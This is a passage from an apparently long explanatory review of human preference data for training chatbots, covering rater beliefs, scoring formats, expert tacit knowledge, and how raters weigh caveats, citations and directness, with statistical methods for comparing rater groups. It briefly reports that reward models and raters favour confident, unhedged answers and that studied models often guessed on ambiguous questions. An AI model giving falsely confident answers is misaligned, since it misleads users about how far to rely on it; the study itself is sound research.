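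For borderline cases in the evaluations, contractors had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This instruction has raters judge by their own needs instead of the user's. Three quarters of the contractors who answered a survey about their backgrounds were under 35, and an older team following the same instruction might have wanted a different kind of help.

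Raters may also have beliefs about the system they are training. A rater who watches a self-driving car take a fast road along a cliff might approve if she expects the trained car to copy the manoeuvre perfectly. If she expects the car to wobble, she might prefer a slower road inland. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, include these beliefs in the usual formula for preferences:

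$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (A_1 - A_2)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but A₁ and A₂ now measure how much better or worse the driving in each video is than the car's expected driving, assuming the car goes on to drive as well as the rater believes it can. The number α sets how reliably the rater picks the video with the higher A.

An invented example with simpler values shows how two raters who want the same things from a car can prefer different roads because their beliefs differ. Suppose both raters give the cliff road 10 points if the car stays on it and −90 if it falls, and give the inland road 5. If p is the chance that the car stays on the cliff road, that road is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) points, which is more than 5 only when p exceeds 95%. A rater who puts p at 99% values the cliff road at 9 points and prefers it. One who puts p at 90% values it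 at 0 and prefers the inland road.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by showing participants 15 pairs of videos of a simulated car. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Each group had 46 people in the final analysis.

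People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the person who had seen the crash favoured caution more would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did.

This is a small effect by the usual convention, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video beforehand. The researchers also excluded 113 of their 259 participants through quality checks, and analysed only the choices people made with extreme confidence. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can influence preferences, but weak evidence of how much they do among people who rate chatbots. For example, a rater who thinks a chatbot often invents medical facts might prefer answers that send users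 to a doctor, but the experiment used driving videos and didn't test this.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations. In their simulations with artificial raters, the trained system usually performed best when the rater had an accurate idea of how often the system made mistakes.

### Checking facts and skipping questions

Raters who are allowed to look things up can reach different verdicts from equally able raters who aren't. Nvidia's guidelines told raters to search the internet whenever they were unsure whether an answer was correct. One of their examples is the question of what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right time is 4 am or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. A rater who checks will reject both answers, while one who can't check has no basis for choosing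 between them, since they differ only in the hour.

For longer answers, letting raters search should narrow the gap between lay and expert raters where it comes from facts that are easy to find. A lay rater can confirm the usual dose limit for paracetamol in a minute. She is less likely to discover that the answer should have mentioned cold remedies, because people look up the claims they see.

Instructions also need to cover questions that a rater doesn't know enough to judge. Nvidia's data supplier assigned each pair to three to five raters, and some raters skipped tasks they couldn't judge effectively. Because raters skipped some tasks and rejected both answers in some pairs, less than 10% of the collection had fewer than three useful judgments.

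If raters may skip questions, the difficult ones go to people who think they can answer them, some of whom will be overconfident. Requiring raters to judge every question gives the developer more judgments, but some may judge answers about kidney disease, for example, mostly by how they look. The same pool of raters could therefore choose different winning answers under the two policies, especially on specialist subjects. Wang and colleagues did not compare the policies, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

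Raters who understand a question may still find two answers equally good. OpenAI encouraged ties in the InstructGPT project, whereas Nvidia removed the option so that raters would look harder for small differences. Without ties, a rater who sees only a slight difference in formatting has to vote based on it. Nvidia later discarded pairs of answers whose votes nearly cancelled out, but if raters share a mild preference for bullet points, their votes will agree and those pairs will stay in the data.

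### Scoring answers singly or comparing them

Developers can ask raters to score each answer on its own or to choose between two. The format can change raters' judgments, even though we might expect a rater who gives one answer a 4 and the other a 2 to prefer the first when she sees them together.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students of computer science. The students judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had made public. They judged the pairs in two formats at separate times, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 in one and choosing the better answer, or neither, in the other. The same two students judged each pair in both formats. The researchers left "quality" undefined so that students would interpret it for themselves.

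To compare the formats, the researchers converted each student's two scores into a preference for the higher-scoring answer, or no preference if the scores were equal.

| Judgments compared | Same preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both scoring singly | 54% | 14% |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% |
| One student, scoring singly and comparing | 60% | 12% |

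Students who switched format agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with another student who used the same format. In about one case in eight, they reversed their preference. In the remaining disagreements, one judgment showed a preference and the other did not.

One pair of answers in the dataset suggests how scoring answers separately and comparing them can lead to different judgments. A user insists on learning how to steal a car, and both answers decline to help. One suggests a ride-hailing app instead, and the other says that the law exists for a reason. A student who sees them separately might give both a 4 for refusing a bad request. If she sees them side by side, she is more likely to notice that one offers a practical alternative while the other lectures, and she has to decide which she prefers.

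Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. But some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. The students did not repeat the task in the same format, so it isn't clear how often they would have changed their minds anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues found considerable inconsistency even when people scored two versions of the same prompt on the same scale.

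The experiment gives stronger evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores. On weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, students agreed slightly more when they scored answers singly (0.48) than when they compared them (0.43). The pairs that caused the most disagreement in each format overlapped by only about 25%, so a developer who discards contested pairs would discard different ones depending on the format. However, only two students judged each pair, so one careless answer is enough to make a pair look contested.

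Dsouza and Kovatchev also collected labels from small language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models' labels mostly agreed strongly with one another, but they differed from the students' labels more than the students' labels differed between formats. These models are far smaller than current leading systems, so these results may not apply to newer AI judges.

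Scores and comparisons matched much more closely in Nvidia's data. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference, compared with 0.55 for a similar measure among the students. The two results are compatible because Nvidia's raters had detailed guidelines and scored both answers just before choosing between them, so they could easily make the two judgments consistent. Wang and colleagues also averaged several raters' judgments after removing outliers, which reduces much of the individual inconsistency.

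Even in Nvidia's data, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed an overall preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of these preferences may be slight, because raters couldn't call the answers equal, but a dataset of scores alone would omit them. Such differences in the data can carry over into the trained model.

### What experts can't put into writing

Better instructions can help only as much as their writers can describe what they want. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Three worked in language-technology research and six in the IT industry. Afterwards, the experts described their backgrounds, wrote down their criteria for each quality and explained their scores for some example proposals.

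The researchers then tried to make a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, give the same scores as each expert. They used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. When they included only the expert's background, the model matched between 20% and 39% of the scores exactly, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered this figure for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it by two percentage points for the other. The largest drop was from 31.7% to 18.3%.

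Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use but can't put into words. Like the psychiatrists in their interviews, the experts gave their reasons only after scoring, and may have tidied them in hindsight. Their standards may also have shifted. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they give only a rough idea of how much experts' scores change.

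The model may have contributed to this result as much as the criteria did. It was small, and developers mostly use model editing to correct individual facts, so the method may have worked poorly with longer descriptions. A person might have made better use of the same criteria. The experiment gives reason to doubt that an expert's written rules contain everything behind their scores, but it doesn't show that such rules make human raters worse.

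Across the experts and the different numbers of edits, the model matched 36% of the scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the judge can find the evidence in the proposal or needs outside knowledge. That explanation doesn't fit every quality. The model did almost as well on market size as on technical validity, though a proposal's text alone seldom shows how big a market is.

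Scored examples seem to have conveyed more than written criteria did. When the researchers left the model unedited and put a few proposals with an expert's scores into its prompt, it matched each of the nine experts more often than it did without examples. For one expert, the match rate rose from 9% to 30%. This method differs from model editing, so the gains don't prove that examples are better than rules. But they suggest that a developer who wants raters to judge like a particular expert should show them some of that expert's decisions along with the criteria.

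## Weighing caveats, source quality and directness

Raters can learn from instructions and worked examples which qualities to look for, but they still have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. Three qualities often conflict in chatbot answers. Caveats are statements of uncertainty, limits or exceptions. Source quality is how reliable the cited sources are and whether they support the claims they are cited for. Directness is how soon and how plainly an answer gives a definite reply or recommendation.

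Suppose someone asks whether to replace an old boiler. One answer lists the exceptions and cites an independent test before recommending anything. Another recommends a new boiler in its first sentence and links to a manufacturer's blog. This is a trade-off pair because the first answer has better caveats and a better source, while the second is more direct. Which one a rater chooses depends on how they weigh those qualities.

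### How raters treat hedged answers

Early evidence suggested that raters disliked hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, investigated why the chatbots of 2023 so rarely expressed doubt. They used an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to questions about capital cities, with about 30 different openings. On average, plain answers ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's...") scored 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers predicts that raters would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time.

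The comparisons behind this reward model were much less lopsided. Across four datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly rarer in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). In pairs where the two texts differed in hedging or emphasis, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of emphasis.

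"Bias" may be too strong, because the analysis didn't check whether the hedged texts were worse in other ways. A model that writes "I'm not sure" may also give less information, and raters may have rejected the answer for that reason rather than for the hedge. One of the four datasets is synthetic, judging by its name, so some of the choices may not be human. Still, later votes on Chatbot Arena also tend to favor confidence (0.10) and disfavor admitting limits (−0.05), on the measure of strength that Findeis and colleagues use.

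Deliberately varying the tone gives better evidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to respond in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

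The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell which caused which, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. But their results on errors suggest that some raters may prefer assertive answers because they like plain speech, while others may mistake assertiveness for accuracy. Giving raters a list of the factual errors should change the choices only of those who make that mistake.

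### What readers do with a caveat

Raters' reactions to hedging matter because hedging affects whether users rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI agent's answers about the capitals of obscure countries, then had them decide whether to rely on the agent or look the capital up later. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the answer sounded certain and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. They also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, so leaving out a caveat had much the same effect as claiming to be sure.

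In other versions of the game, new participants saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. When Marvin hedged only on wrong answers, they decided correctly 97% of the time. In a second version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants decided correctly 76% of the time when his signals were misleading and only 86% of the time when they were accurate. In a third version, Marvin hedged on five correct answers instead, and participants decided correctly 66% of the time when his signals were misleading and 98% of the time when they were accurate. People therefore recovered from needless caveats but not fully from false confidence.

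Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. Reading a caveat also carried no penalty in the game, but a user who reads ten a day may start to skip them.

People who speak different languages may also give a caveat different weight. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play a similar trivia game in English and a second language. They were more likely to ignore a hedge and rely on the answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so "I think" may be less of a warning to them. The study measured reliance, not preferences between answers, but its result suggests that two rater groups could disagree about how much doubt the same caveat expresses.

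### Informative and defensive caveats

An informative caveat helps the reader judge a particular answer, for example by pointing out a doubtful claim or a person for whom the advice is wrong. A defensive caveat would fit almost any answer on the subject and mainly protects whoever gives the advice. If someone asks about taking ibuprofen, "it can make some blood-pressure tablets less effective" is informative, while "this is not medical advice" is defensive.

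Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model chooses it from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the model picked. 210 British adults read parts of these conversations and decided whether to accept each move. The researchers varied the model's messages but kept its moves the same.

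| Message to the participant | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With an exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. An exact description helped because participants could compare it with the piece they wanted. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, but only the researchers could place them so accurately, because they already knew which moves were wrong.

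The last row is closer to what a real system could do. The model's reported uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 69% of them fell on wrong moves. Since the model was wrong about 64% of the time anyway, a hedge was almost no help in identifying a wrong move. The hedges also put participants off correct moves. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good, but participants' ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the description.

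Hedges that models add without being asked are somewhat more informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, asking each question in full and again with a key detail missing. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, or about 2.2 times as often when they were wrong.

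That ratio shows how much a hedge should change a reader's estimate that an answer is wrong. Across both versions of the questions, about 44% of the answers were wrong, or odds of roughly 0.8 to 1. Multiplying by 2.2 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that a hedged answer is wrong. Answers without a hedge were wrong 40.2% of the time. A defensive caveat that appears on every answer has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the reader's estimate.

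A rater who can't check the facts therefore has some reason to mark down a hedged answer from these models. But the absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

An expert rater may welcome informative caveats and dislike defensive ones. An engineer reading about boilers, for example, might value a warning about a particular fault but find "consult a qualified professional" tiresome. But none of these experiments had experts choose between the two kinds, and some experts want caveats that others would call defensive. In Jafari and colleagues' experiment, the strictest psychiatrist gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI.

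Existing data could also obscure the distinction between informative and defensive caveats. Findeis and colleagues found little difference between experts and non-experts on acknowledging uncertainty, but they treated it as a single trait. If experts reward informative caveats and penalise defensive ones, the two effects could cancel out.

Whether a caveat is informative also depends on the reader. Sadi and colleagues asked the models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. They asked each question anonymously and then as a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher. Claiming expertise did not reduce the number of answers with a safety caveat. A lay rater might learn something from a caveat that a physician might regard as filler. If the prompt doesn't say who is asking, raters have to guess whether the answer is for an expert or a layperson.

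### What counts as a good source

Readers can check an answer by opening its citations, but counting them is quicker. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how members of the public respond to citations. They added a section to Chatbot Arena in which two anonymous models searched the web and answered the same question, and the person who had asked it voted on the answers. Between March and May 2025, 11,650 people in 136 countries held about 24,000 conversations and cast 12,652 votes.

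The researchers then extended the Bradley-Terry model to include both a general score for each model and the difference between the two answers on features such as length or number of citations. Each feature gets a coefficient, which is positive if voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. The coefficient for citations was 0.209. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one more unit of citations on the standardised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

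Voters also preferred some kinds of source to others. With the number of citations held constant, the coefficient was −0.071 for citing Wikipedia, 0.073 for technology sites such as Stack Overflow, 0.061 for community platforms such as Substack and 0.057 for social media. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or too old for questions about current events. A voter could reject Wikipedia as a source for last night's sports score and still trust it on other subjects.

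To see whether voters noticed poor citations, the researchers had language models check about 800 conversations. The models broke the answers into claims, read the cited pages and judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient for supporting citations was 0.29, almost the same as the 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

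Voters may therefore reward citations without checking them. However, these figures are all correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were also attached to inferences that went only slightly beyond the source. A voter who opened the page might still have accepted the inference.

Researchers judged citations more strictly in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training.

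| Feature of the answer | Public voters on Search Arena | Researchers on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Longer | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| More contradicting citations | not significant | counted in the row above |

The most striking difference is the change of sign for irrelevant citations, which we would expect if researchers checked their sources. But Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so researchers may have objected mainly to the contradicting ones. The platforms also differ in ways other than who votes. Both answers on SciArena drew on the same 30 passages and abstracts from scientific papers, which left little room for one answer to cite worse sources than the other. We also can't compare the sizes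 of the coefficients exactly, because each team standardised its measurements on its own data.

In a small trial, four researchers compared SciArena with commercial search tools. The commercial tools sometimes cited blogs and media articles, which the researchers considered less trustworthy. Search Arena's voters tended to favour some community sites. The two groups probably had different questions in mind, and a blog may be a poor source on protein folding but a good one on fixing a laptop.

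A later analysis of the researchers' votes seems at first to contradict Zhao and colleagues. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. They had separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they calculated as

$$D = -\left(p_1 \log_2 p_1 + p_2 \log_2 p_2 + \dots + p_n \log_2 p_n\right)$$

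Here p₁ is the first source's share of the citations, p₂ is the second source's, and so on for all n sources. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but the diversity stays at 2. Citing eight sources once each gives a diversity of 3.

If the diversity of sources stays the same, more citations often mean more repetition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase for the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Researchers may have liked a wide range of sources and disliked repeated citations of the same ones. Zhao and colleagues' single coefficient of 0.039 would combine these opposing effects.

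Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller collection of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators at PhD level. These annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. But length had a larger effect, raising it by 21.4 points, so these experts still favoured longer answers even though they paid careful attention to references.

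The task can change what experts want from citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews, especially when one answer had many more than the other. It describes an answer with only five citations as far too thin for a review. A reader who wants an overview of a field has good reason to value coverage, even if they would find 30 citations excessive in an answer about one experiment.

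Hou and colleagues note that developers often give expert raters few criteria, because telling experts how to judge seems presumptuous. They recommend clear citation rules and tools that show raters the relevant passage. These tools could help raters see when a source doesn't support a claim, but raters could still disagree about whether a well-supported claim from a blog is better than a vaguer one from a journal.

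AI judges need access to the sources too. In the same paper, four language models compared answers but could not open any links. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years in one answer's reference list made the models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links so that they led to the wrong papers lowered their preference for it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points.

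### What directness gains and risks

A direct answer saves the reader time and gives them something to act on. Raters clearly dislike the opposite extreme, a refusal to answer a reasonable request. Hosking and colleagues also had crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, while other crowdworkers scored the texts for overall quality. Refusals lowered the quality scores more than any other error, and far more than factual mistakes did.

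Experts also dislike answers that avoid the question or lack detail. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 difficult cases from SciArena, in which researchers had rejected both answers or rejected one from a leading model. The five common failures they identified included skirting the main point with tangential information and giving headlines without the necessary detail.

How much people prefer longer answers depends on what they ask. On Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact. Someone who wants a train time has less use for extra paragraphs than someone comparing pensions. Length is only a rough measure of directness, because a long answer can still give its recommendation in the first line.

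The main risk of directness is committing to an answer too early. Sadi and colleagues tested this by removing a key detail from each question. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts.

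Stating the assumption would often be a good compromise. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" answers immediately and lets the reader correct a misunderstanding. Caveats and directness don't always conflict. For example, "Replace the boiler, unless it's still under warranty" is a direct recommendation with an informative caveat.

Raters may nevertheless penalize a sensible request for clarification. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, two of the researchers scored the models' answers under a rubric that treated such a request as declining to answer, but they marked many of these requests as incorrect answers. Both raters judged 19 of the same requests and marked all 19 incorrect, so their high agreement didn't reveal the mistake. The team found it only in a later audit, and changed 247 labels. Raters with the same habit would tend to choose a guess over a clarifying question when comparing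 two answers.

That was a mistake, because the rubric had settled the matter. Raters can also disagree about directness without anyone making a mistake, because they differ on how far an assistant should steer people. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' experiment, for example, might well have disagreed about a firm recommendation.

The evidence on directness is thinner than the evidence on caveats or citations. A refusal differs in much more than timing from an answer that is slow to reach its point, and Hosking and colleagues' authoritative answers differed in confidence as well as directness. A better test would compare two versions of the same answer, one with the recommendation at the beginning and one with it at the end.

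### One pair of answers and two sets of weights

Suppose answer X tells the owner of the old boiler to replace it and links to the manufacturer's blog. Answer Y explains when a repair would make sense, cites an independent test and recommends replacement at the end. Suppose also that, on a common scale, Y scores 0.6 higher than X on caveats and 0.5 higher on source quality, but 0.5 lower on directness.

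Each group has a weight for each quality. The difference between the answers' scores is

$$r(Y) - r(X) = 0.6\,w_{\text{caveats}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{sources}} - 0.5\,w_{\text{directness}}$$

A positive weight means that the group wants more of a quality, and a negative weight means that it wants less.

| Quality | Y minus X | Group 1's weight | Effect on Group 1's score | Group 2's weight | Effect on Group 2's score |
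|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Source quality | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Directness | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | | −1.05 |
| Chance of choosing Y | | | 75% | | 26% |

The last row comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Group 1 usually chooses Y, and Group 2 usually chooses X. Neither group has made an error. Both noticed the same caveats, judged the same source more reliable and saw that Y took longer to reach its recommendation.

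Either group could be the experts. Heating engineers might be in Group 1 because they have seen people replace boilers that needed only a cheap part. Or they might be in Group 2 because they know most boilers of this age need replacing and think mentioning the exceptions will only confuse the owner.

How much the groups disagree depends partly on the answers they compare. Suppose the developer moves Y's recommendation to the first sentence, so that Y is as direct as X and otherwise unchanged. The score difference rises to 1.6 for Group 1 and −0.05 for Group 2. Group 1 now chooses Y 83% of the time, and Group 2 49%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 49 percentage points to about 34, although neither group's weights have changed.

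Group 2's negative weight on caveats may also be misleading. Suppose 0.2 of Y's advantage on caveats comes from informative ones and 0.4 from defensive ones. If Group 2 gives informative caveats a weight of 1 and defensive caveats a weight of −1.25, the total effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, as in the table. A developer who measured caveats as one quality would conclude that Group 2 dislikes them, even though it values informative caveats as much as Group 1 values caveats in general.

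The mistake would lead to wrong predictions for other answers. If all 0.6 of the extra caveats were informative, Group 2's score difference for the original pair would be 0.6 + 0.25 − 1.0 = −0.15, and it would choose Y 46% of the time. The single weight of −0.5 would still predict 26%.

The coefficients from Search Arena and SciArena are real estimates of such weights, though for features that are easier to count. Adding up separate effects is a simplification, because the value of one quality may depend on another. Hou and colleagues tested whether the effect of citation diversity depended on an answer's length, and found a significant dependence in only one of their ten statistical models.

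Raters can also weigh the same quality differently depending on the subject, as the smaller effect of length on factual questions suggests. For example, raters who find caveats tedious in an answer about boilers may insist on them in an answer about chest pain.

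## Testing whether two groups differ, and on what

Developers can't observe how a group of raters weighs caveats against directness, but before training any model they can test whether two groups weigh them differently. A few hundred comparisons are enough to reveal a large difference.

### Judging the same pairs

Both groups should judge the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions and internet access. If physicians judge medical answers while lay raters judge recipes, any difference in their choices could come from the answers rather than the raters. At least two people from each group should judge each pair, so that the developer can see how often members of the same group agree. The two answers should appear in random order, or a habit of picking the one on the left could look like a preference for its content.

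The developer also sorts the pairs into kinds before anyone votes, such as trade-off pairs and pairs in which one answer is better in every way. *Diverging Preferences* lists causes of disagreement that are a useful starting point. Sorting after the votes are in makes it too easy to define a kind around whichever pairs the groups happened to disagree on.

Each rater should also see some pairs twice. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, which draws on the same ratings as their work described earlier, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

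They also advise collecting 15 to 20 repeats to estimate one person's consistency. If 5% of pairs are repeats, a rater has to judge 300 pairs to reach 15 repeats. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If a rater would agree with herself 80% of the time in the long run, her result on 20 pairs could easily be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. Combining the repeats of a whole group gives a more reliable figure.

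### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest summary of the results is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Cohen's kappa, which formed part of the measure of strength in *Feedback Forensics*, also allows for chance agreement, p_e. When two raters choose between two answers, this is

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

where a and b are the shares of pairs in which each rater chose the answer on the left. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse.

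Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs. If each chooses the left-hand answer half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each chooses the left-hand answer 90% of the time, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11, so they agree slightly less often than two raters with that habit would by chance.

Kappa also depends on how the developer records the choices. Suppose every member of a group has an 85% chance of choosing the cautious answer in any trade-off pair. Two members then agree on 74.5% of pairs, because 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If the developer records each choice as "cautious" or "direct", p_e is also 0.745 and kappa is 0, because agreement that comes from the group's shared preference for caution counts as chance agreement. If the developer instead records "left" or "right", and the answers appear in random order, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.49.

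### Why one overall figure misleads

In an invented example, one answer is plainly better in 80% of the pairs, and every rater in both groups picks it with probability 0.95. In the other 20%, which are trade-off pairs, each Group 1 rater picks the cautious answer with probability 0.85 and each Group 2 rater with probability 0.15.

| Kind of pair | Share of all pairs | Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups |
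|---|---|---|---|
| One answer plainly better | 80% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Trade-off pairs | 20% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| All pairs | 100% | 87% | 78% |

Two raters agree if they pick the same answer, whichever it is. When one answer is plainly better, they agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. On trade-off pairs, a Group 1 rater and a Group 2 rater agree with probability 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%. The bottom row averages the two kinds of pair, weighted by their shares.

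On trade-off pairs, raters from different groups choose opposite answers about three times out of four, but a developer who saw only the bottom row might think the groups were nearly interchangeable.

Agreement also understates small differences for a mathematical reason. If p and q are the probabilities that a member of each group chooses the cautious answer, then

$$\text{average agreement within groups} - \text{agreement between groups} = (p - q)^2$$

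The 70-point difference on trade-off pairs therefore lowers agreement by 0.7², or 49 points. A 10-point difference lowers it by only one point, which a developer would almost certainly miss. Agreement is useful for checking whether each group has a shared standard, but comparing how often each group chooses the cautious answer measures the difference between the groups better.

### Settled preferences and improvised ones

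Agreement of 74.5% within Group 1 could arise in two ways. Every member might be torn and choose the cautious answer 85% of the time, or 85% of the members might always choose it and the rest never do. The developer can distinguish these cases by showing raters the same pairs again. Torn raters would repeat their earlier choice only 74.5% of the time, while raters in a divided group would always repeat it. If the group is divided, the developer may want to find out what the other 15% have in common.

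Repeats can also reveal that some raters had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues support this possibility with sixty years of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy questions, asked months apart, had a correlation close to zero. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changed survey results. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

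Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar responses among raters in PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. They examined 44 cases in which the same person gave the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as having no real attitude behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as failures in the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the next.

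These numbers don't show how common such responses are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also inferred the causes from the conversations and scores, without asking the raters.

A changed score also doesn't always mean that the rater had no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues treated two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as equivalent, based on a single researcher's judgment. One person scored the harmfulness of one request at 100 and the other at 0. But the 91 people who scored both requests gave the one that openly mentioned ignoring alarms 14.9 points more on average, so some raters may have been responding to a real difference.

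Even so, the argument matters for comparing groups, because a group with no preference can look like it has a different one. Suppose Group 1 chooses the cautious answer 85% of the time and Group 2 guesses. Agreement between the groups is then 50%, compared with 74.5% within Group 1. The developer might conclude that Group 2 cares less about caution. But members of Group 2 would also make the same choice only half the time when shown a pair again, and a model trained on their choices would be learning from guesses.

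Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, because repeated pairs can't show that two groups understand "helpful" differently.

### Separating raters from instructions

If experts follow one set of instructions and lay raters follow another, any difference in their choices could come from the people, the instructions or both. A crossed design separates these causes by having some members of each group work under each set of instructions. The figures in this invented example are the share of trade-off pairs in which raters chose the cautious answer.

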